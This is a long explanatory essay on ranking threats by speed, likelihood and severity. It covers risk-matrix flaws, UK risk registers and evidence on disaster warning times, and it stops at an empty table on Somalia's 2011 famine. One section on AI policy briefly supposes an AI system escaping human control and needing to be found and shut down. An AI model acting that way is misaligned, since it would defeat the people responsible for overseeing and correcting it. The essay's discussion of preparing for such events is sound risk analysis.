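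An expected-loss figure can also hide contestable choices. In late 2025 FEMA changed its source of data on social vulnerability, which changed the vulnerability value for more than half of counties. GAO found that FEMA had not tested how the change affected the overall risk scores, and recommended that it consistently run and publish such tests. The Department of Homeland Security, FEMA's parent department, disagreed, saying that it had already done a sensitivity analysis and that there was no need for more without regular updates to the index.

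### The trouble with adding ordinal scores

Organisations that lack such data often use ordinal scales, on which a 4 is worse than a 3 but not by any fixed amount. Many plot the scores on a risk matrix, or heat map. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps fewer than one in ten. The matrix may give two very different risks the same rating, or give the smaller risk the higher one.

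Krisper illustrates the error with an example from Cox. One machine spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Under an American military standard, both would fall in the highest frequency category, but the small spill's severity would be negligible. The small spill would therefore rank as a medium risk and the large one as a high risk, even though the small spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week.

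The errors are worst when the likelier hazards are the less severe ones. Suppose a matrix rates probability and severity as low or high, with the dividing line at 0.5 on scales from 0 to 1, and each hazard's probability and severity add up to 0.75. A hazard with probability 0.4 and severity 0.35 gets two low ratings and has an expected loss of 0.14. A hazard with probability 0.1 and severity 0.65 gets one low and one high rating, but its expected loss is only 0.065. Every hazard with two low ratings has a larger expected loss than every hazard with a high one, so a manager would do better to choose at random than to follow the matrix.

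The blog Eight to Late (2009) explains that ranking errors can occur even when probability and impact are uncorrelated, but a correlation between them can make errors more likely. *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* (Rozell, 2015) notes that negative correlation is common in terrorism assessments, where the least likely attacks would do the most damage. Lists of catastrophic risks often have the same pattern.

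A third score makes the choice of arithmetic matter even more. Rozell compares two hypothetical bioterrorism agents, each rated from 1 to 6 on accessibility, transmissibility and virulence. Agent A scores 3, 3 and 6, while agent B scores 4, 4 and 4. If 3 and 4 count as medium and 5 and 6 as high, agent A looks worse because only it has a high rating. Adding the scores produces a tie at 12, while multiplying them makes agent B look worse, by 64 to 54. (Rozell's text gives the smaller product as 36, but the order is the same.) The ranking would be just as arbitrary if the third score were for speed.

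Adding scores does make sense on logarithmic scales, where each step multiplies the underlying quantity by the same factor, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the quantities. The car-safety standard ISO 26262 roughly follows this approach. According to Krisper, engineers rate a hazard's severity, exposure and controllability on logarithmic scales and add the ratings. A total of 10 puts the hazard in the strictest safety class, and a total of 6 or less puts it in the most lenient. Controllability is about whether people can avoid harm once a dangerous situation arises, so it plays much the same role as e × q.

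A speed score could work the same way, but it would have to measure the share of harm that remains after people respond, 1 − e × q, rather than hours or days. It would also need a much smaller range than most speed scales have. Suppose each step on the probability and severity scales stands for a factor of ten. The fast and slow threats in the example differ by a factor of 3.3, or about half a step, and the largest possible difference, a factor of five, is 0.7 of a step. A speed scale from 1 to 5 with equal weight could change the total by four steps, equivalent to making a threat 10,000 times worse. That range would be right only if a timely response prevented 99.99 per cent of the harm.

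Defenders of matrices reply that better design would solve much of the problem. Talbot, who writes about risk management, argues that critics often analyse badly designed matrices and rely on vague descriptions of risks, which would weaken any method. There is some evidence that design matters. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments with 2,699 participants in total. A matrix was not always better than plain text, but people understood it better when the labels on a nonlinear scale also rose nonlinearly. The Winton Centre at Cambridge designed a matrix whose cells grow as the risk increases, and people using it answered 11 of 18 questions correctly. The UK's 2020 National Risk Register used a matrix of this shape.

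Better labels do not help when the top category has no upper limit. *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices*, a 2013 paper by Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel, describes a scale on which every loss above $20 million counts as catastrophic, according to a summary by the Society of Petroleum Engineers. A $50 billion loss, about the size of BP's from the Macondo oil-well blowout, would get the same score as one of just over $20 million. The three researchers also found no published scientific study showing that matrices improve risk-management decisions. Their criticism applies to likelihood and impact scores as much as to any speed score, so it supports estimating quantities where possible but does not favour two columns of ordinal scores over three.

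### The value of waiting

Speed affects the cost of protection as well as the harm, because a slow threat may let people learn more before they spend money. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, showed that when a decision is irreversible and better information is coming, an analysis that ignores the chance to learn makes the irreversible option look better than it is, because it leaves out the value of keeping the choice open.

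Suppose a suspected threat has a 10 per cent chance of being real. If it is real and nobody acts, it will cause $1,000 billion of damage. A protective programme costs an unrecoverable $60 billion and prevents 80 per cent of the damage if it starts before the point of no return. A government can start the programme now, or wait a year and find out whether the threat is real.

| Plan | Expected cost if the point of no return is more than a year away | Expected cost if it is less than a year away |
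|---|---|---|
| Start now | $80 billion | $80 billion |
| Wait, then start only if the threat is real and there is still time | $26 billion | $100 billion |
| Never start | $100 billion | $100 billion |

Starting the programme now costs $60 billion for certain and leaves a 10 per cent chance of $200 billion in damage, for an expected total of $80 billion. If the threat is slow, waiting leaves a 10 per cent chance of paying for both the programme and the remaining damage, for an expected total of 0.1 × (60 + 200) = $26 billion. Waiting therefore saves an expected $54 billion, because there is a 90 per cent chance that the programme will not be needed. If the threat is fast, waiting saves nothing, because the programme would start too late. A slow threat therefore deserves less worry now, even if its full damage would be just as great.

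This advantage disappears if the government doesn't notice the point of no return passing. It would then learn that the threat was real, spend $60 billion on a programme that no longer worked and suffer the full damage, for an expected cost of 0.1 × (60 + 1,000) = $106 billion. If h is the chance of this happening during the year, waiting costs 26 + 80 × h billion dollars on average, which is cheaper than starting now if h is below 67.5 per cent.

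For a larger catastrophe, the government can accept much less risk of missing the deadline. If the threatened damage were $10,000 billion and nothing else changed, waiting would be better only if h were below about 7 per cent. Giving a threat low priority just because it develops slowly is therefore dangerous, particularly if, like a silent infection, it may pass the point of no return unnoticed.

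None of this requires a speed score. The analyst can calculate the expected cost of each plan, accounting for what people may learn and when, and compare threats by the cost of the best plan for each. But the analyst has to estimate h, which may be as hard as estimating q.

### Threats without a track record

FEMA can look up decades of hail losses, but nobody has a record from which to estimate q or e for a catastrophe that has never happened. q depends on how soon someone would recognise the threat and how quickly governments would agree on what to do. An assessor who gives a single severity has to assume something about q and e, often without stating it.

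Two assessors can agree on a threat's severity for different reasons. Suppose both estimate that it would kill an average of 50 million people after response, compared with 100 million if nobody reacted. One expects a response that always arrives in time and prevents half the deaths. The other expects a response that would prevent every death but has only a 50 per cent chance of arriving in time, so the threat would kill either nobody or 100 million people. The first assessor would want a more effective measure and the second a quicker one, but a list showing only severity after response would not show this difference. Curtis and Carey note that quantitative methods may imply more precision than the inputs support, and that the assumptions behind the numbers may not be apparent.

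An assessor who doesn't know q can still calculate the expected loss from q's average, as long as q is unrelated to severity. If q might be anything from 0.1 to 0.9, with an average of 0.5, the example threat has an expected loss of 6.0 million deaths. But the threats that develop too fast for a response may also be the ones that do the most harm. Suppose the threat is equally likely to take a mild, slow form that would kill 20 million people, with q at 0.9, or a severe, fast form that would kill 180 million, with q at 0.1. The average severity is still 100 million deaths and the average q is still 0.5, but the expected loss is now about 8.6 million deaths. An assessor who estimates severity and speed separately and then combines the averages will underestimate the expected loss by about 2.6 million deaths.

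Expected loss can handle this case if the analyst works through each form of the threat separately. That means asking how fast each form would be, and a separate speed rating is one way to make sure the analyst does so. The rating can't supply the missing evidence, however. Rozell warns that a scoring method can make subjective judgements look objective, and a 5 for speed can do that as easily as a severity of 50 million deaths. Rozell recommends simple quantitative estimates, along with unranked descriptions of the risks and expert judgement.

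The decision analyst is right about threats such as hail and most storms, where past losses or realistic tests show how much harm remains after people respond. A speed score would only distort the ranking in those cases. People who want a separate rating have the better case when the severity figure leaves out the response, or when nobody can say what response it assumes. They should still keep the rating out of the total and record the reasons for it, including the range of q they consider plausible. For the example threat, a range from 0.1 to 0.9 means an expected loss of 2.8 to 9.2 million deaths, so a threat with a well-supported estimate of 5 million could belong above or below it.

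## Whether fast or slow threats should come first

Planners who agree that speed matters can still disagree about which threats deserve attention first. A planner might prioritize fast threats because nobody can correct a mistake during a catastrophe that is over in an hour, or slow threats because societies have usually declined over decades or centuries. The British government keeps separate lists of fast and slow threats.

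### The case for fast threats

In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) contrasts nuclear war, which carries a small risk of sudden catastrophe, with climate change, a gradual process in which some catastrophe is certain and the main question is how bad it will be. Ord expects new threats to be more like nuclear weapons, with sudden breakthroughs, "precipitous catastrophes" and only a few people responsible. Among emerging technologies, he worries most about biotechnology and AI.

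A catastrophe can be sudden even if the technology that causes it develops gradually. For example, engineers could spend thirty years improving a technology that then kills millions of people in a day.

Ord also suggests giving extra weight to risks that are soon, sudden or sharp. A sharp risk comes without smaller disasters to serve as warnings. Since nobody can learn from an extinction, Ord concludes that people must act before such a threat strikes.

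The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 shows how much a little time to reconsider can matter. President Kennedy had agreed that if the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane, the United States would strike Cuba at once. When they shot one down, Kennedy changed his mind and sent a secret ultimatum instead. American leaders did not know that the Soviets had more than 90 tactical nuclear weapons on the island to destroy an invasion fleet. An automatic strike might have started a nuclear war.

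Intercontinental missiles later left much less time to respond. Each side could destroy most of the other's missiles with thirty minutes' warning, so both kept many of their own ready to launch within ten minutes. That gives a response ratio of 0.33, before adding the time to detect an attack and decide what to do. But preparing to respond faster can create a new danger, since missiles on high alert are more likely to be launched by accident or because of a false alarm.

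The opposite view appears in *Things usually end slowly* (Base, 2022), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. One commenter on the post would still put fast threats first. If AI and a slow decline, through economic stagnation, falling birth rates or political decay, were equally likely to end humanity, the commenter would put most of the effort into AI, because a civilisation that took centuries to dwindle would have centuries to recover.

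A slow threat can safely wait only if recovery takes less time than the decline allows. If a decline will become irreversible in 200 years and would take 150 years to reverse, people can wait up to 50 years before they start. If it would take 199 years to reverse, they can wait only one. Both declines are slow, but the second is nearly as urgent as a fast threat. Urgency depends on how long people can safely wait, which is the time left to act minus the time the response takes. For a fast threat this number is negative, so people have to prepare before they see any sign of it.

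Another reply is that a slow collapse probably wouldn't kill everyone, because people would adapt. The disasters that could kill everyone are mostly those too quick to adapt to, or those in which an intelligent adversary defeats each adaptation. If so, fast threats could cause most extinctions even if most declines were slow. Suppose that 90 of every 100 serious declines are slow and 10 are fast, and that 1 per cent of the slow ones and 50 per cent of the fast ones end in extinction. The slow declines then cause 0.9 extinctions and the fast ones cause 5, so about 85 per cent of extinctions come from fast declines. These figures are invented, but they show why counting past declines cannot settle which kind is more dangerous.

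Speed is also only one of several reasons for giving a threat priority. *A Critique of The Precipice*, a forum essay by four participants in a critical-reading exercise, describes two hypothetical people who disagree about whether AI or nuclear war should come first. One chooses AI because it has the highest probability and may give no warning shots. The other chooses nuclear war because it could happen sooner and could leave humanity more vulnerable to other threats. Ord gives no rule for combining these considerations, so each person could emphasise the ones that support their existing view. The four critics also object that Ord makes little attempt to estimate how much people could do about each risk. Such estimates are particularly important for fast threats, because putting one first would waste money if no standing defence would work against it.

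### The evidence that things end slowly

Base started from claims that an extinction would take days, weeks or months, and asked how long such events had taken in the past. For each civilisation or empire, Base looked up the last period in which it flourished and the earliest and latest plausible dates for its end. An empire that last flourished in 200 and ended between 400 and 450, for example, would have declined for 200 to 250 years. Most declines took years, decades or centuries, and rapid collapses were the exception.

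For species, Base looked at the five great mass extinctions, each of which wiped out more than 70 per cent of species.

| Mass extinction | Million years ago | Species lost | Estimated duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| End Ordovician | 444 | 86% | About 30 million years |
| Late Devonian | 360 | 75% | 500,000 to 25 million years |
| End Permian | 250 | 96% | 200,000 to 15 million years |
| End Triassic | 200 | 80% | Less than 10,000 years |
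| End Cretaceous | 65 | 76% | 1,000 to 71,000 years |

Base concluded, with low confidence, that people should expect a slow decline unless they have very strong evidence for a fast one. Base relied mostly on quick searches, said that choosing when each decline began was the most ill-defined part of the method, and became only slightly more worried about slow declines as a result.

The fossil record is poor evidence on this question because it can't show that an extinction was rapid. If palaeontologists can date a layer of rock only to within 10,000 years, a species that died out in a week looks the same as one that took 9,000 years. Fossils are also rare, so the latest known fossil of a species usually dates from well before it died out. Species that all died on the same day can therefore seem to have vanished one after another. Base acknowledged that the record would not show declines lasting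 months or years.

A mass extinction also takes longer than the extinction of any one species in it. If a thousand species each die out within a century, but at different times over 50,000 years, the mass extinction lasts 50,000 years. An asteroid probably caused the most recent mass extinction. Many species may have died within a few years of the impact, although the table's estimates of its length run from 1,000 to 71,000 years. Since humanity is one species, a commenter suggested looking at single species instead. The commenter recalled that whales, elephants and rhinoceroses had declined steeply after people arrived or invented better ways to hunt them.

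Base found little evidence on single species. Neanderthals were most numerous about 52,000 years ago and disappeared 17,000 to 24,000 years later. For the desert rat-kangaroo, an Australian marsupial, Base gives a decline of 100 to 160 years, counting from the first recorded encounter in the early 1840s. But that range mainly measures how long naturalists had known about the animal. Its decline may have begun long before they found it, or only in the last few years of that period.

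The historical record is clearer for empires but raises a different problem. The length of a decline measures how long the harm lasted, not how long people had to stop it. An empire might lose a decisive battle in its fifth year of decline and survive for another two centuries with no chance of recovery. The end of an empire is also much less severe than an extinction, since most of its people usually live on under other rulers.

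The most common objection in the replies was that ancient empires are the wrong comparison. Nobody could destroy a city in an instant before 1945, so the speed of Rome's decline shows little about a nuclear war. Base had already said this was the most likely way for the argument to be wrong. The post's data partly support the objection, because they suggest that declines have been getting faster. Base's possible explanations include faster wars, more contact between states, and economic growth that lets rivals rise more quickly. If the trend is real, an average over all of history overstates how long a modern collapse would take, although the change is from centuries to decades, which is still much longer than days.

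The historical record deserves less weight when people already know how fast a threat moves. A missile takes about half an hour to cross between continents, and the slow decline of many empires shouldn't change that estimate. The record is more useful for threats whose mechanism nobody understands, such as a general loss of trust in government. In those cases it gives a reason to doubt confident predictions of a sudden collapse, but it doesn't show that slow threats are more important.

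### Slow threats that make fast ones worse

A stronger argument for putting slow threats first is that they weaken a society before something else strikes it. Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Lauta and Matthijs Maas made this argument in *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (2018), reprinted in Beard and Hobson's *An Anthology of Global Risk* (2024). Researchers usually start with a hazard, such as an asteroid or a virus, and ask whether it could destroy humanity. Liu, Lauta and Maas also examine vulnerability, the features of a society that make it easy to harm, and exposure, the ways hazards reach those weak points. They argue that several processes, none of which would look like a catastrophic risk on its own, could interact to destroy a society.

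The size of a hazard, such as a volcanic eruption, may matter less than what lies in its path. In another chapter of the anthology, Lara Mani, Asaf Tzachor and Paul Cole map active volcanoes against places where much of the world's trade or manufacturing is concentrated. They find that even a fairly small eruption could do harm around the world if it struck one of those places. The eruption might take hours, but it would be so damaging because trade had become concentrated there over decades.

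Such a disaster is hard to classify as fast or slow. A list of hazards would probably include the eruption as a fast threat and leave out the decades of growing dependence. This is one reason to look for slow processes deliberately, especially since, as Beard and Hobson point out, they make poor stories and do not easily hold people's attention. But the argument shows only that a boring apocalypse is possible, and gives no estimate of how likely it is.

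There is better evidence that slow threats make particular fast ones worse. The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* says that climate change makes severe weather more likely and more damaging. About 6.3 million properties in England are at risk of flooding, and climate change could raise that to 8 million by 2050. The analysis also says that antimicrobial resistance, the spread of microbes that drugs no longer kill, adds to the danger from outbreaks. The UK Health Security Agency calls this resistance a key factor in how badly several health risks will affect the country over the next five years.

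These indirect effects can be larger than the direct ones. Suppose drug resistance would kill an expected 1 million people directly. Without resistance, a pandemic has a 10 per cent chance of occurring and would kill 100 million people if nobody responded. A timely response would prevent 80 per cent of those deaths and has a 50 per cent chance of happening, so the pandemic's expected toll is 6 million deaths. If resistance raises the chance of a pandemic to 12 per cent and lowers the chance of a timely response to 40 per cent, the expected toll rises to 8.16 million. Drug resistance is then responsible for 3.16 million expected deaths, 1 million directly and 2.16 million through the pandemic.

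Adding these figures counts the extra 2.16 million deaths twice, because preventing either threat would avoid them. The sum of 8.16 and 3.16 million is 11.32 million, but the expected total is only 9.16 million. A planner can use each figure to value the removal of one threat, but adding them would exaggerate the benefit of removing both.

Fast threats can make slow ones worse too. A nuclear war could destroy the institutions that a country needs to deal with climate change or an ageing population. The argument from amplification is therefore a reason to rank threats with many harmful side effects higher, whether they are fast or slow. A list that scores only direct harm will rank these threats too low.

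### Two lists in the UK

The British government separates acute risks from chronic ones. Acute risks are discrete events that need an emergency response, such as a flood or a terrorist attack. The government lists them in the *National Risk Register 2026*, the public version of a classified assessment, published in July 2026. Chronic risks are continuous challenges that wear down the economy, security or way of life over many years. The government covers these in a separate document, the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, first published in July 2025.

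The two lists do not divide threats strictly by speed. The acute register includes pandemics, which the UN's disaster-reduction office would classify as slow-onset. Some subjects are on both lists in different forms. A cyberattack is an acute risk, for example, and the changing nature of cyber threats is a chronic one.

According to *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the register contains 95 risks, including eight linked scenarios. Officials write a reasonable worst-case scenario for each and rate its likelihood and impact from 1 to 5. A likelihood rating of 1 means a chance below 0.2 per cent, and a rating of 5 means a chance above 25 per cent. Officials rate a pandemic from an unknown pathogen 5 for impact and 4 for likelihood, a chance of 5 to 25 per cent.

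Even these scores are not fully comparable. The government assesses accidents and natural hazards over five years but malicious threats over two, because these can change more quickly. A 5 per cent chance over five years is about 1 per cent a year, while a 5 per cent chance over two years is about 2.5 per cent a year. A cyberattack may therefore be about two and a half times as likely in a given year as a flood with the same likelihood rating.

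The government does not give chronic risks ratings like these because, it says, their "systemic and enduring nature" makes assessments based on probability and impact less effective. Climate change, for example, is already happening, so it is more useful to ask how much damage it will do than how likely it is to happen in the next five years. That damage depends on many other trends.

Officials instead reviewed the evidence on each of 26 chronic risks, developed scenarios for the future and mapped which risks would affect one another. The published analysis covers 25 of them because the government is still reviewing its entry on end-to-end encryption. A typical entry describes the present situation, the main vulnerabilities, possible developments and links to other risks. The UK Government also suggests that businesses and other organisations choose several chronic risks, perhaps at random,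 imagine how they might combine, and trace the consequences over the next twenty years or more. This exercise may reveal a danger nobody had considered, but it can't show whether addressing that danger deserves more money than flood defences.

Scoring chronic risks on the acute register's scale would not solve the problem, because that scale covers too short a period. For example, a fast threat with a 1 per cent chance of happening each year and a toll of 10 million deaths would cause 100,000 expected deaths a year. A slow threat might cause none for ten years and then 300,000 a year. Over the first five years, the fast threat would cause 500,000 expected deaths and the slow threat none, but over fifty years the slow threat would cause 12 million and the fast threat 5 million. Yet the best time to act against the slow threat might be within those first five years.

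Using a longer period and wide ranges of severity would allow a rough comparison of chronic and acute risks. FEMA's index already measures losses from both drought and tornadoes in dollars, though it can use past records for those hazards. For biodiversity loss or weakening international institutions, the ranges might be too wide to support many firm conclusions. They would still show when a chronic risk could plausibly be worse than a highly rated acute one, which two separate lists cannot show.

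Officials do connect the lists in one direction. The minister Dan Jarvis (2025) told Parliament in a written answer, *Climate Change*, that officials reviewing the register consider how long-term trends could change the likelihood and impact of acute risks. The 2026 guide requires the officials responsible for each risk to give evidence of this at every update. Part of the harm from climate change therefore appears in the scores for floods and heatwaves. But each flood score combines the effect of climate change with other causes of flooding, and nobody adds up the increases due to climate change.

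The 2026 implementation report on the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) keeps the two-list system and recommends using the lists together to plan for both immediate crises and the trends behind them. The government is also reviewing its method for the classified assessment, with changes due from 2027. The stated aims are to take better account of vulnerable people, make the analysis more robust and consider several scenarios for each risk. They do not include a common scale for acute and chronic risks, although considering several scenarios would let officials assess a fast and a slow form of the same threat.

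### AI on the chronic list

AI is the hardest case for this system because it could do harm at very different speeds. It may reduce employment over decades, help criminals carry out a cyberattack within hours, or escape human control suddenly or gradually. According to Tech Monitor, the 2023 register described the risks of AI as "spanning chronic and acute". The government now classifies AI as a chronic risk.

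The AI entry in the *Chronic Risks Analysis* covers bias, job losses, disinformation, crime and a possible arms race between countries. It also links AI to two acute risks, because AI could help attackers design biological weapons or carry out more sophisticated cyberattacks, but it does not mention a loss of human control. In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios. Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, did not commit to this, but replied that the science and technology department had a separate AI risk register that included them. A week later Kanishka Narayan (2026), a minister in that department, wrote in another answer that the government was preparing for possible "very rapid progress" in AI. The guide to the July 2026 register still gives AI as an example of a chronic risk, and none of the new entries it describes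 is a loss-of-control scenario.

The government has therefore recognised the danger, but it has spread AI across three lists with no published way to compare them. This affects preparation as well as ranking, because officials test the country's emergency capabilities against planning assumptions drawn from reasonable worst-case scenarios. Unless the classified assessment contains a scenario for losing control of AI, the tests will cover that event only through its consequences, such as a power cut or a data service failure.

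Preparing for consequences is sensible, since a hospital needs a backup generator whatever caused the power cut, but it works less well when the response depends on the cause. After a storm, engineers can repair the grid without worrying that the storm will adapt to what they do. If an AI system had caused the damage, they might first need to find it and shut it down, which would require people with the authority and technical means to do so. Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies* describes a September 2025 report on British readiness for AI security incidents, in which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, warned of a growing risk of major incidents, including disruption to critical infrastructure.

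The chronic list may also be updated too rarely to keep up with AI. The government calls the analysis a snapshot and plans a new edition before the end of the current Parliament, whereas it updates the classified assessment of acute risks continuously. The AI entry cites an estimate that the computing power used to train AI doubles every three to four months, which would mean 8-fold to 16-fold growth in a year. At that rate, the assessment could be badly out of date well before the next edition.

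The government could keep the long-term trend in AI on the chronic list and put specific emergencies on the acute one, as it already does for climate change and cyber threats. A loss of control over AI that required a response within hours would count as an acute risk. Officials would have to estimate its likelihood with very little evidence, but even a wide range would let ministers compare it with a pandemic or a national power cut.

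## How much warning time reduces losses in disasters and famines

Fast threats deserve priority only if people can use extra time to reduce the harm from slow ones. Natural hazards are a good test of this because many recur often enough to measure, and their warning times range from a few seconds to most of a year.

### Seconds and minutes

An earthquake alert gives people a few seconds, in which they can crouch under a table. Researchers have mostly had to use models to estimate the benefit for a whole city. In the US Geological Survey's HayWired scenario, an imagined magnitude 7 earthquake near San Francisco injures about 18,000 people, and alerts could prevent up to 1,500 of those injuries (about 8 per cent) if everyone dropped to the floor and took cover. Most of the remaining harm depends on how well people built the city years earlier.

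Tornadoes provide better evidence, because about a thousand strike the United States each year and the National Weather Service keeps records of its warnings. *Tornado Warnings, Lead Times and Tornado Casualties* (Sutter and Simmons, 2006) found that, for tornadoes between 1986 and 2002, warnings at some lead times reduced injuries by more than 40 per cent. Deaths fell as the lead time rose to about 15 minutes, but tornadoes with longer warnings killed more people than similar tornadoes with no warning. A few very deadly storms had a large effect on that last result, so it is weak evidence that long warnings are harmful, though it does suggest that they add little benefit.

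A family with a basement needs only a few minutes to reach it, and a family without one can do little with the rest of an hour's warning. Simmons told Live Science in *Early Tornado Warnings Not Always Helpful* that in the most violent tornadoes, an hour's warning probably helps people outside a reinforced room no more than two minutes' warning would.

Simmons reports in *The Economic and Societal Impacts of Tornadoes* that 45.5 per cent of tornadoes between 2000 and 2004 came with five minutes' warning or less. Extending those warnings to between 6 and 15 minutes could reduce deaths by 21 per cent. Deaths were also concentrated in mobile homes, which accounted for 43 per cent of tornado deaths but only 7.6 per cent of American housing. Two tornadoes killed 21 people in mobile homes in Lake County, Florida, in 2007, but Simmons found no deaths in homes built after 1994, the year stricter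 wind standards took effect for coastal areas.

Forecasters who warn earlier, or on weaker evidence, risk more false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* estimates that a one-standard-deviation increase in the local false-alarm rate raises expected deaths by 12 to 29 per cent, presumably because people start to ignore warnings. This effect is about as large as that of lead time, so gaining extra minutes through less reliable warnings might not save any lives.

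Estimates for dam failures level off in a similar way. The mining company OceanaGold uses a table from the Graham method for predicting deaths from such floods. Where the water would destroy homes but leave trees or wreckage to climb onto, the table gives a death rate of 15 per cent with less than 15 minutes' warning, 4 per cent with 15 to 60 minutes and 3 per cent with more than an hour. For every 1,000 people in the water's path, the middle warning time saves about 110 more lives than the shortest, and the longest saves about 10 more than the middle one.

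A wildfire is different because it grows while firefighters are on their way. *How to stop wildfire* (2026), an essay by an investor in firefighting technology, gives an illustrative example of a fire that covers two acres after 20 minutes and 300 acres after another 20. Such a fire doubles about every three minutes, so a crew that could put it out at minute 20 may be unable to at minute 40. The investor acknowledges that firefighters often cannot stop a fire at all in the strongest winds.

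A tsunami may take hours to cross an ocean, which gives people on distant coasts time to walk to high ground. After a magnitude 8.8 earthquake off Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula in July 2025, the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center sent its first threat messages within ten minutes. According to Global Issues' *From Japan to Rwanda, early warnings are saving lives* (2026), Japan evacuated about 1.9 million people. Ecuador moved more than 2,300 out of high-risk parts of the Galápagos, hours before waves of about 1.3 metres arrived. People used the warning time, but these figures don't measure how many lives it saved. In December 2004 a tsunami took about two hours to reach Sri Lanka and India, but the Indian Ocean had no warning system. With a warning, tens of thousands of people who died there might have had time to move inland.

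### The 30 per cent claim

Publicity for warning systems often includes the claim that 24 hours' notice of a hazard cuts the damage by 30 per cent. PreventionWeb's *Are we stating the facts?* traces the number to a graph in a 2012 World Bank study, and then to research on a single American river basin. Day (1970), in *Flood Warning Benefit Evaluation*, used a computer model to estimate flood damage to urban homes along 116 stretches of the Susquehanna and its tributaries.

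Day's model started with estimates of the damage if nobody had warning, then subtracted the damage to belongings that a family could have moved. Day did not measure what households saved after real warnings.

| Warning | Expected damage per year | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| None | $3.04 million | – |
| 12 to 24 hours | $2.36 million | 22% |
| More than 24 hours | $2.12 million | 30% |

The savings are for the case in which every household acts on the warning, and they exclude deaths, businesses, farms and cars. Most of the saving comes with the shorter warning. Even unlimited time would not raise it above 30 per cent by this method, because a family can move its furniture but not the building. Sandbags, plywood and pumps could save 39 per cent, but would cost about three-quarters as much as they saved.

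Savings also varied widely around the average. In the Paxton Creek area of Harrisburg, where most homes stood on low ground, the longer warning cut expected damage from $73,000 a year to $36,000. In Carbondale it saved almost nothing. Floods there mostly seeped into basements, and many residents had already moved their belongings out permanently, so there was little left for a warning to save.

Engineers used to treat these results more cautiously. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *ETL 1110-2-540* (1996) told planners to use the "day curve", a graph of damage reduction against warning time, as a maximum when checking whether their claimed benefits were reasonable. It also recommended drawing up a local curve where possible. Publicists later presented this maximum, which applied to homes on one river, as a typical result for every hazard. PreventionWeb advises against using the figure at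 all.

A British formula shows how far the real saving can fall below the maximum. *Development of economic appraisal methods for flood management and coastal erosion protection* gives it as:

damage avoided = potential saving × share warned in time × share available to respond × share able to respond × share responding effectively

If the potential saving is 30 per cent and each of the four shares is 80 per cent, the actual saving is 0.30 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 12 per cent. Forecasters can improve only the first share by giving more notice. The other three depend mostly on households and the help they get.

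Kreibich, Hudson and Merz (2021) found in *Knowing What to Do Substantially Improves the Effectiveness of Flood Early Warning* that flood warnings in Germany reduced financial losses only when people knew what to do. They analysed 4,468 cases of flood loss between 2002 and 2013, matching households that had at least an hour's warning with households that did not but were similar in water depth, past flood experience and other factors. However, the households rated their own knowledge after the flood, and those that had lost little may have remembered being better prepared than they were.

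A much deadlier flood in Germany in July 2021 killed 134 people in the Ahr Valley and damaged about 8,800 buildings there, according to *Assessing the impact of early warning and evacuation on human losses* (Silva, Eleutério and colleagues, 2025). In a survey afterwards, 29 per cent of residents said they had received no warning, and more than 40 per cent of those who did receive one had not known how to protect themselves and their homes.

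### Days of warning and the cyclones of Bangladesh

With a few days' notice, people can leave an area, and those who stay can protect more of what they own. According to Global Issues, 48 hours' notice of heavy rain was enough for a tea farmer in Rwanda to reinforce her terraces, clear the water channels and store her dried leaves.

Aid agencies can also send people money before a flood arrives. In July 2020 the World Food Programme sent about $53 each to more than 23,000 households in Bangladesh as a river flood approached. Ashley Pople and colleagues compared them with similar households that had missed the payment. Households that were paid were 36 per cent less likely to go a day without eating during the flood. The agency hadn't assigned the payments at random, so some of the difference may have another cause.

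Bangladesh is also the best-known success for cyclone warnings. A cyclone in 1970 killed at least 300,000 people in what is now Bangladesh, and another killed 138,000 in 1991. Cyclone Sidr, a very strong storm that struck the country directly in 2007, killed about 4,200. Cyclone Fani killed fewer than 20 people there in 2019, according to TechYes, but it is a less fair comparison because it had weakened over India before it reached Bangladesh.

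Warnings alone could not have achieved this. After the 1991 cyclone, Caryn Bern and colleagues surveyed 45 clusters of houses where 1,123 people had lived. Nearly 22 per cent of those who did not reach a brick or concrete building died, but everyone who reached one survived. The sample was not random, and people near a solid building may have been safer in other ways. Even so, the survey suggests that for many people, having somewhere to go mattered more than another day's notice.

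Over the following decades Bangladesh built thousands of cyclone shelters and strengthened its coastal embankments. Forecasts improved, and tens of thousands of volunteers carried warnings from house to house. Roads, phones and incomes also improved. Nobody has cleanly separated the effects of these changes, and they probably depend on one another, since a shelter saves few people if they don't know when to enter it. PreventionWeb notes that the benefits of the country's cyclone warnings also required investment in shelters.

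The same problem affects the UN's global figures. In November 2026, 136 countries, or 70 per cent, reported having a warning system that covers several hazards, 17 more than in March 2025. Global Issues reports that disaster mortality is 6.1 times lower in countries with substantial or comprehensive systems than in those with limited or moderate ones. Better warnings may not account for the whole difference, because countries that have them also tend to have better buildings, roads and hospitals. UNDRR's *Global Status of Multi-Hazard Early Warning Systems 2025* (2025) notes that warning systems are more comprehensive where wider plans for reducing disaster risk are more advanced.

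Coverage is worst in some of the places that need it most. A year earlier, only 43 per cent of small island developing states had reported having an early warning system, according to WMO's *Global Status of Multi-Hazard Early Warning Systems 2025* (2025). The UN wants these systems to protect everyone by the end of 2027. It is also trying to get help to people before disasters strike, and in 2025 such early action reached 9.6 million people in 54 countries.

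### Somalia's eleven months

A drought can leave months to act. Governments can import grain, agencies can send cash and vaccinate children against measles, and herders can sell animals while they still fetch a good price. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) studied its own work during Kenya's 2017 drought and estimated that each dollar it spent on early help for livestock brought households about $3.50 in benefits.

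Somalia had almost a year of warnings before the famine of 2011. Many came from FEWS NET, a famine-warning service that the US government funds.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
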